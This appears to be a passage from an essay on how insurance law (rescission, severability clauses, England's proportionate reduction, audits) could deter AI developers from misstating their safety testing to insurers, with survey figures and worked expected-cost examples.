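### Does severability make directors less careful?

Companies want outside directors who are independent of management, but they are the people least able to tell whether management has lied to the insurer. A law professor's blog post on *TIG Ins. Co v. Homestore, Inc* (2006) called the decision another reason never to become a director of a public company, since people who knew nothing of the fraud would have to pay for their own defence. The Corporate Counsel Business Journal advises directors to insist on severability. Severability may be especially important for an AI developer,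 which needs some directors who understand the technology and are willing to challenge the chief executive.

One argument against severability is that the insurer is innocent too. In a 1992 decision quoted in the same journal, a federal judge in Louisiana observed that either result would cause hardship to an innocent party. The insurer used false information to set one price for all the directors, and under a severability clause it must still cover most of them.

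Severability may also weaken directors' reasons to check what management tells the insurer. A director who could lose all cover because of a false answer has a strong reason to ask for the test log before the company applies. With full severability, the director keeps cover without asking, and might even be safer not knowing what the log shows.

The events at Cutter & Buck partly support both sides. Managers hid the false sales from the outside directors for about two years, so the threat of losing cover did not lead the board to find them. But one of those directors, Fran Conley, found them within about three months of becoming interim chief executive. The evidence was available to someone with the authority to look for it, but an outside director who attends a few meetings a year rarely has that authority.

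I think the argument for protecting outside directors is stronger, because rescission removes cover from directors who asked careful questions and got false answers, just as it does from those who asked nothing. Directors protected by a severability clause still have reasons to be careful, since a claim can exceed the policy limit and damage their reputations. But this is an argument about incentives, and the court decisions and lawyers' articles don't measure how directors behave with and without the clause.

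An insurer can reduce the problem by writing the severability clause so that directors count as knowing anything they suspected and deliberately avoided confirming. English law already treats companies this way. The outside director in the example would keep cover, while the head of safety, who saw the gap in the log, would have to explain why nobody asked about it.

Directors may not get the severability clause they want. According to PropertyCasualty360, insurers routinely included severability when they were competing hard for business. After the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, insurers narrowed D&O cover and charged much more for it, according to K&L Gates. An AI developer that already struggles to find enough insurance may have to choose between a higher limit and a better severability clause. For an outside director, the better clause may be worth more, since a high limit is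 no use if the insurer rescinds the policy.

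## How often are these remedies used, and do they keep safety statements accurate?

Insurers appear to reject few commercial claims outright because of what the business said when it applied. They raise the issue more often than they reject claims over it, and they usually settle. The evidence is thin. There seems to be no public count of how often American insurers rescind commercial policies, the best British figures predate the Insurance Act 2015, and none of the figures concern AI.

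### What the figures show

The most careful estimate is in the Law Commission's *Updating insurance contract law* (2012). The Commission counted 41 reported British judgments on businesses' duty of disclosure over ten years, 26 of them from the English High Court. Fewer than 4 percent of claims started in the relevant division reach trial, so the Commission estimated that those 26 judgments came out of about 700 lawsuits.

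The Commission relied on a 2010 survey of Airmic's members for evidence about disputes that never got to court. Of 111 respondents, 31 percent said an insurer had raised non-disclosure against them in the previous five years, and only about half of those thought the claim had ended satisfactorily. Five percent had been in litigation over it. If the 31 percent rate held for all 6,320 British companies with more than 250 employees, there were about 4,000 disputes in ten years, or roughly 150 for every High Court judgment. The decided cases are therefore a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample.

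Estimates of how much money insurers withhold are rougher. In 2007 the consultancy PwC, working for the Association of British Insurers, tentatively put wholly rejected claims at 2 to 4 percent of commercial property claims by value, or £70 million to £140 million a year. Insurers later told the Commission that this was too high. The Commission itself guessed that insurers raised non-disclosure in about 4 percent of property claims by value, settled three-quarters of those and rejected the rest. It thought the problem was smaller in other kinds of insurance, but gave no figure for liability policies like the ones AI developers buy.

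The 2015 Act doesn't seem to have changed much for large companies. Airmic's *10 Years of the Insurance Act 2015* reports a spring 2025 survey of 58 risk managers, which the association conducted with the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Only 6 percent had seen more disputes since the Act. Most had never had an insurer accuse them of a deliberate or reckless breach, but Airmic says that for the whole industry "no good data is available". The respondents were experienced insurance buyers, and the law firm represents policyholders.

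Insurance cases in the courts have risen by 180 percent in ten years, according to Mactavish, an adviser to companies that buy insurance, cited in CIR Magazine's *UK Insurance Act fails to curb rise in litigation*. That figure covers every kind of insurance dispute, including those that followed Covid lockdowns and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so it doesn't show that insurers are challenging more applications. When an insurer won a fair presentation case in July 2026, *Cometsambre v Lloyd's Insurance Company*, its lawyers at HFW called the win "rare" in their briefing *Insurance Act 2015*.

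For the United States, the only evidence of how often insurers use these remedies is lawyers' impressions, which conflict. An article in The Brief (2017), an American Bar Association magazine, reported that suits to rescind D&O policies had become rarer because companies had negotiated terms that make rescission harder. In *Don't Cash That Refund Check*, a podcast by Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that acts for policyholders, Lynda Bennett says that insurers are "getting increasingly aggressive" about rescission. These impressions could both be accurate, because the article described an earlier period and Bennett sees the policyholders who need a lawyer.

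Some uses of these remedies leave no public record. An article in Insurance Times describes letters in which insurers tell policyholders that they are avoiding a policy, reducing a claim or recovering money already paid. The writer is concerned that policyholders can't always see the evidence behind the letter. If a business gives up at that point, its case never appears in the court statistics.

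### What D&O insurers told two law professors

Court statistics can't show what insurers do between selling a policy and receiving a claim. To find out, two American law professors, Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, interviewed 41 people in the D&O business between late 2004 and early 2006 (*Predicting Corporate Governance Risk*, 2007). Twenty-one were underwriters, from 14 companies. The others were brokers, actuaries, claims specialists, lawyers and the risk managers who buy the policies.

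The professors began with contacts suggested by leaders of the Professional Liability Underwriting Society, a trade association, then followed those contacts' referrals. Interviews made sense because D&O prices and limits were not public. But the professors acknowledge that this method can't show how common a practice is, and people who recommend one another may think alike.

Before selling a policy, underwriters asked detailed questions about how a company was run and tried to charge riskier companies more. They paid more attention to what they called "culture" and "character" than to formal structures. An underwriter taking the same approach to an AI developer would care more about what happened the last time a member of its safety review committee objected to a release than about whether its safety framework creates such a committee.

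Baker and Griffith (2007) report in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* that D&O insurers didn't monitor companies' governance during the policy or control defence costs once a claim arrived. Insurers also didn't systematically make cover depend on preventive measures. "D&O insurers do almost nothing to monitor the public corporations they insure," Baker and Griffith concluded, in a passage quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Changing the Guard* (2020). This is partly because managers choose the insurance and have little wish to be supervised by the insurer.

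Baker and Griffith (2008) found in another set of interviews, reported in *How the Merits Matter*, that courts almost never decide shareholder lawsuits. Every claim that survives the early motions gets some payment, and the shareholders' lawyers and the company often work together to make the insurer settle.

A fraud exclusion that requires a court's final finding is of little use to an insurer if the case settles first. A credible threat to rescind is more useful, because the insurer can offer to drop it if the company pays part of the settlement itself. The Law Commission heard about similar bargaining in England before the 2015 Act, when avoidance was the only remedy. One lawyer described insurers who began by offering nothing and ended up paying half, and predicted that under the new rules they would start at a third and end at two-thirds.

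This makes American and English law more alike in practice than in their rules. In the worked example, an American insurer with an even chance of rescinding the $50 million policy might well settle for about $25 million, while the English formula gives $30 million.

The interviews are now two decades old, and insurers' habits may be changing. Miazad (2024) interviewed insurance experts and found that D&O insurers were beginning to monitor how companies govern climate risk. Miazad argues that insurers are doing this because climate change, unlike ordinary mismanagement, threatens their industry's own finances. AI could give insurers a similar motive. Three providers account for over 80 percent of AI deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, so a flaw in one provider's model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

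### Why insurers hold back, and why they check late

D&O insurers get most of their business through brokers they know personally. A broker whose client loses its cover over a marginal error can send the next client to another insurer. The Law Commission's sources said that insurers paid many doubtful claims out of goodwill when competing for customers, but the sources expected this to stop when insurance became scarce. An insurer that discovers it has been charging too little is also more inclined to reread the application. A developer could therefore give a loose answer while insurers are lenient and have to defend it later, once they have become stricter.

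Insurers may also overlook bad behaviour because they expect to keep the customer. Verstein (2022) argues in *Changing Guards* that they tolerate even the worst governance because they can recoup their losses through later premiums. Verstein proposes forcing companies to change D&O insurers periodically. A new insurer would have no past losses to recover and would have to read the developer's safety statements afresh. But few insurers will cover a frontier developer, so rotation would be hard to arrange.

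Litigation is expensive too. Using 41 cases from London's Commercial Court, the Law Commission found an average cost of about £400,000, with a median of £157,200 and one case above £5 million. (Its estimate that these disputes cost £46 million a year is less reliable, because the calculation assumes 6,350 disputes outside court when the survey implied about 4,000 in total.)

Costs like these make it pointless to go to court over a £200,000 claim, but they matter very little when $50 million is at stake. PwC found that insurers were most likely to decline large claims, because they investigated those more closely. The low overall rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after an $80 million loss.

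The same arithmetic explains why insurers often check statements only after a claim. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, three of them make large claims each year, and properly checking one company's records costs $100,000. Checking every company in advance costs $10 million, while checking only the three claimants costs $300,000. The Law Commission called checking after a claim "underwriting at claims stage" and thought the old law encouraged it. An insurer that missed a non-disclosure at the start kept the full premium if there was no claim, and could avoid the policy if there was one.

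The 2015 Act reduced that advantage, but insurers still prefer not to commit themselves in advance. In Airmic's 2025 survey, 65 percent of respondents had discussed with their insurers what a reasonable search for information would involve. Fewer than a quarter said insurers had been willing to approve the search they made. Airmic suspects insurers were waiting to see whether a claim arose.

Late checking makes much less sense when insuring AI developers. An insurer covering three developers, each paying a $3 million premium, could check all three in advance for $300,000, about 3 percent of those premiums.

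### How strong is the deterrent?

A developer deciding how carefully to describe its testing might weigh the expected cost of getting it wrong:

expected cost = chance of a covered loss × chance the insurer finds the misstatement × chance the remedy succeeds × cover lost

The table shows this calculation for two imaginary companies. The inputs are invented except for $300 million, the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover in 2025. For simplicity, each loss uses up the whole policy limit.

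| | Small AI company | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $40 million | $1 trillion |
| Cover lost | $10 million | $300 million |
| Chance of a covered loss in the year | 5% | 20% |
| Chance the insurer finds the misstatement | 50% | 70% |
| Chance the remedy succeeds | 40% | 50% |
| Expected cost | $100,000 | $21 million |
| Expected cost as a share of value | 0.25% | 0.0021% |

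Relative to company value, the deterrent is about 120 times as strong for the small company as for the large developer. If the large developer has annual revenue of $50 billion, it sells about $960 million of services a week. Skipping a test to release a model one week earlier would be worth more than $21 million if even 3 percent of a week's revenue were extra profit. Raising the probabilities wouldn't strengthen the deterrent much. Even if the loss, the discovery and the remedy were all certain, the developer would lose $300 million, or 0.03 percent of its value.

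For the small company, an expected cost of $100,000 may be too low. If it can't pay a $10 million claim from its own money, it goes bankrupt and its owners lose the full $40 million, which raises their expected cost to $400,000. If the company were worth only $2 million, its owners could lose no more than that, and their expected cost would fall to $20,000. Economists call a company with too few assets to pay its debts to victims "judgment-proof". The threat of losing cover works best on companies that are worth a lot but have little cash.

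Whether a misstatement pays also depends on how much premium it saves, which was $2 million in the worked example. Suppose the correct premium of $5 million equals the expected claims, with a 10 percent chance of a loss that uses up the $50 million limit. If the developer lied and the insurer has a 35 percent chance of discovering and proving it after such a loss, the expected cost of losing coverage is $1.75 million. That is less than the $2 million saved, so the lie is profitable on average unless the insurer's chance is at least 40 percent.

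In England, the insurer reduces its payment to an honest but careless developer by $20 million. Even if the insurer always found and proved the mistake, the developer's expected cost would be 10 percent of that, or $2 million, which is the amount it saved. If discovery is less than certain, the developer gains on average. Proportionate reduction is fairer than avoidance, but on these assumptions it gives a developer no financial reason to pay for a careful search of its test logs, whereas New York's harsher rule does.

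The true cost could be higher. A developer that repeats a false answer at every renewal risks losing several policies. In the *Kelemen* case, the court let the insurer rescind five consecutive policies, according to the Professional Liability Underwriting Society's *Claims Made Bites* (2025). A false statement can also bring fines, investor lawsuits and bad publicity.

The executives who sign the application could lose their own cover, and $300 million matters more to them than to a trillion-dollar company. Outside directors have less reason to worry. Baker and Griffith cite research by Black, Cheffins and Klausner, who found that outside directors paid out of their own pockets after a trial only once between 1980 and 2006.

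### Can insurers act as a check on safety claims?

Some scholars think insurers can do more than punish false statements afterwards. In 2012, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators who set standards and monitor behaviour. Cristian Trout develops the idea for AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. An insurer can set the price by risk, monitor the policyholder, require certain practices and refuse claims when the policyholder breaks the terms. An insurer that has relied on a developer's published statement about its testing may lose $50 million if the statement is false, while most other readers lose nothing directly.

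Trout doesn't expect the present market to make good use of this. The article proposes a law that would require leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised mutual, which is an insurer they own together. The law would also stop them from relying on pure captives. A single insurer would have an advantage in checking safety statements because a developer that disliked its questions couldn't switch to a competitor. Members of a mutual would also have to pay for one another's concealment. But because they are rivals, each would worry about who else might see its test results. Trout's employer sells AI cover and would benefit from such a law, though the article states that the company didn't fund it.

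Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the sceptical case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout summarises their examples, insurers have failed to make policyholders more careful, failed to coordinate with each other, and charged too little to win customers. Some have encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by box-checking or hiding information. In 2025 Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the lessons of cyber insurance to AI safety, again stressing the limits of insurance. Cyber insurers could ask a simple question about multi-factor authentication, and still ended up arguing about the answer after an attack. The answer to "Do you test adequately for dangerous capabilities?" is much harder to judge, because experts disagree about what adequate testing is.

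The two camps disagree less than it seems. Trout treats it as undisputed that insurance sometimes reduces harm, and the argument is over how often and under what conditions. On disclosure, Baker and Griffith's interviews partly support both sides, since underwriters asked searching questions before the sale but not after it. The optimists' case depends on insurers being able to tell a true safety statement from a false one before there is a loss, which insurers of frontier developers mostly can't do at the moment.

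### When it is safer not to know

Fear of losing cover might also make a developer's records worse. In England, a developer may have to disclose a written objection from its head of testing, but an insurer would find it much harder to discover a worry that nobody wrote down. Severability clauses can make it safer for an executive not to read a report. A cautious lawyer could reasonably question whether the company should commission a red-team report that might raise its premium or later void its policy.

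In the formula, a developer that writes less down lowers the chance that the insurer finds the misstatement. If that chance fell from 70 to 35 percent, the large developer's expected cost would fall from $21 million to $10.5 million. The developer would also have learned less about its own models, which is a much bigger problem for everyone else.

There is no public evidence that an AI developer has avoided a safety investigation for this reason. The English rules on reasonable search and deliberate ignorance limit what a company could gain by doing so, and good records can help its case in a dispute as well as hurt it.

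Insurers can change the incentive through the contract. For example, they could promise not to rescind over any past omission that the developer finds and reports within, say, 30 days, and charge an agreed extra premium instead. Trout and colleagues would have insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, so a company without written records would struggle to get its claim paid. But the report might reveal that the application was false, so a developer will be reluctant to investigate frankly unless the insurer says in advance whether it may use the findings to rescind. Trout and colleagues also want an anonymous national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation.

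### Audits, tests and certificates

An outside check before the policy starts would avoid many of these disputes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify leading developers' safety and security claims, with access to internal records, staff and models. It lists insurers among the groups that need such checks.

They describe four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and auditors at that level depend heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. For now, an audit can catch honest mistakes but may miss determined deception, so insurers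 will still need the threat of avoidance to deter it.

A simple audit would be enough to catch many false statements. In the worked example, an auditor could have found the October gap in an afternoon by comparing the list of releases with the test log. The insurer would then have charged $5 million for $50 million of cover that nobody could dispute because of that gap. Judging whether the tests were any good is far harder.

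Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model changes. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail, and new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. An insurer could write a policy that requires a new check after any of these events.

An insurer may hesitate to commission audits, because English law treats it as knowing what is in the reports it commissions, so each one removes a possible defence. It may not see the reports that others commission. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full versions to boards, executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing only summaries or redacted copies. An insurer that wants the full report should make access to it a condition of cover.

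The developer would normally choose and pay the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. To limit this, the proposal calls for compulsory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as one already does for the auditors of American listed companies. The proposal's authors have interests too. Two work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one for the certification company UL Solutions, and several for organisations that evaluate AI models.

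Trout and colleagues would use scores from their preferred technical tests to help set the price, much as a car insurer uses a driving record, and test again during the policy. Where relevant, they would add "chaos testing", deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest responds. They also suggest that insurers work with the companies that supply AI models to monitor a policyholder's controls. That could work well for a bank that runs agents on someone else's model, but it doesn't help with a frontier developer, which would be monitoring itself because it is the supplier.

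For certification, they point to Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to address the new hazards of electricity. They want similar standards for AI agents, accredited auditors to check companies against them, and insurers to approve applications faster when a company has a good audit report. Unlike a lamp, an AI model may change every few weeks after it passes a test, which weakens the comparison. The authors include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, which would like to sell AI cover, and of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models insurers would test.

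### Who pays the people who were harmed?

Rescission doesn't cancel the developer's debt to the people its model injured. A developer with billions in revenue can pay it. But if a small company has $3 million in cash and owes injured users $10 million, rescission would leave those users with at most 30 cents on the dollar, and less if the company has other creditors. Any premium the insurer returns goes to the company.

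The injured people had no part in the insurance application and probably never saw it, yet they bear much of the loss when it is wrong. In English law, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets them claim directly from the insurer if the company is insolvent. But the insurer can generally use the same defences against them as against the company, including avoidance and proportionate reduction.

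The law sometimes limits those defences when insurance is compulsory. A British car insurer must generally pay an injured third party even if the driver lied on the application, and can then try to recover the money from the driver. Since 2019, the insurer can avoid paying the third party only if it obtained a court declaration before the accident. In Germany, a compulsory liability insurer usually has to pay the victim up to the legal minimum even when it owes the policyholder nothing.

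A government that made AI developers buy insurance would have to decide whether to copy these rules. If it did, an insurer could still threaten to sue a rich developer for the money it had paid to victims. The right to sue a bankrupt startup would be worth almost nothing, so the insurer would bear the cost of the startup's false statement. Insurers would therefore have a strong reason to look at a startup's test logs before selling it a policy.
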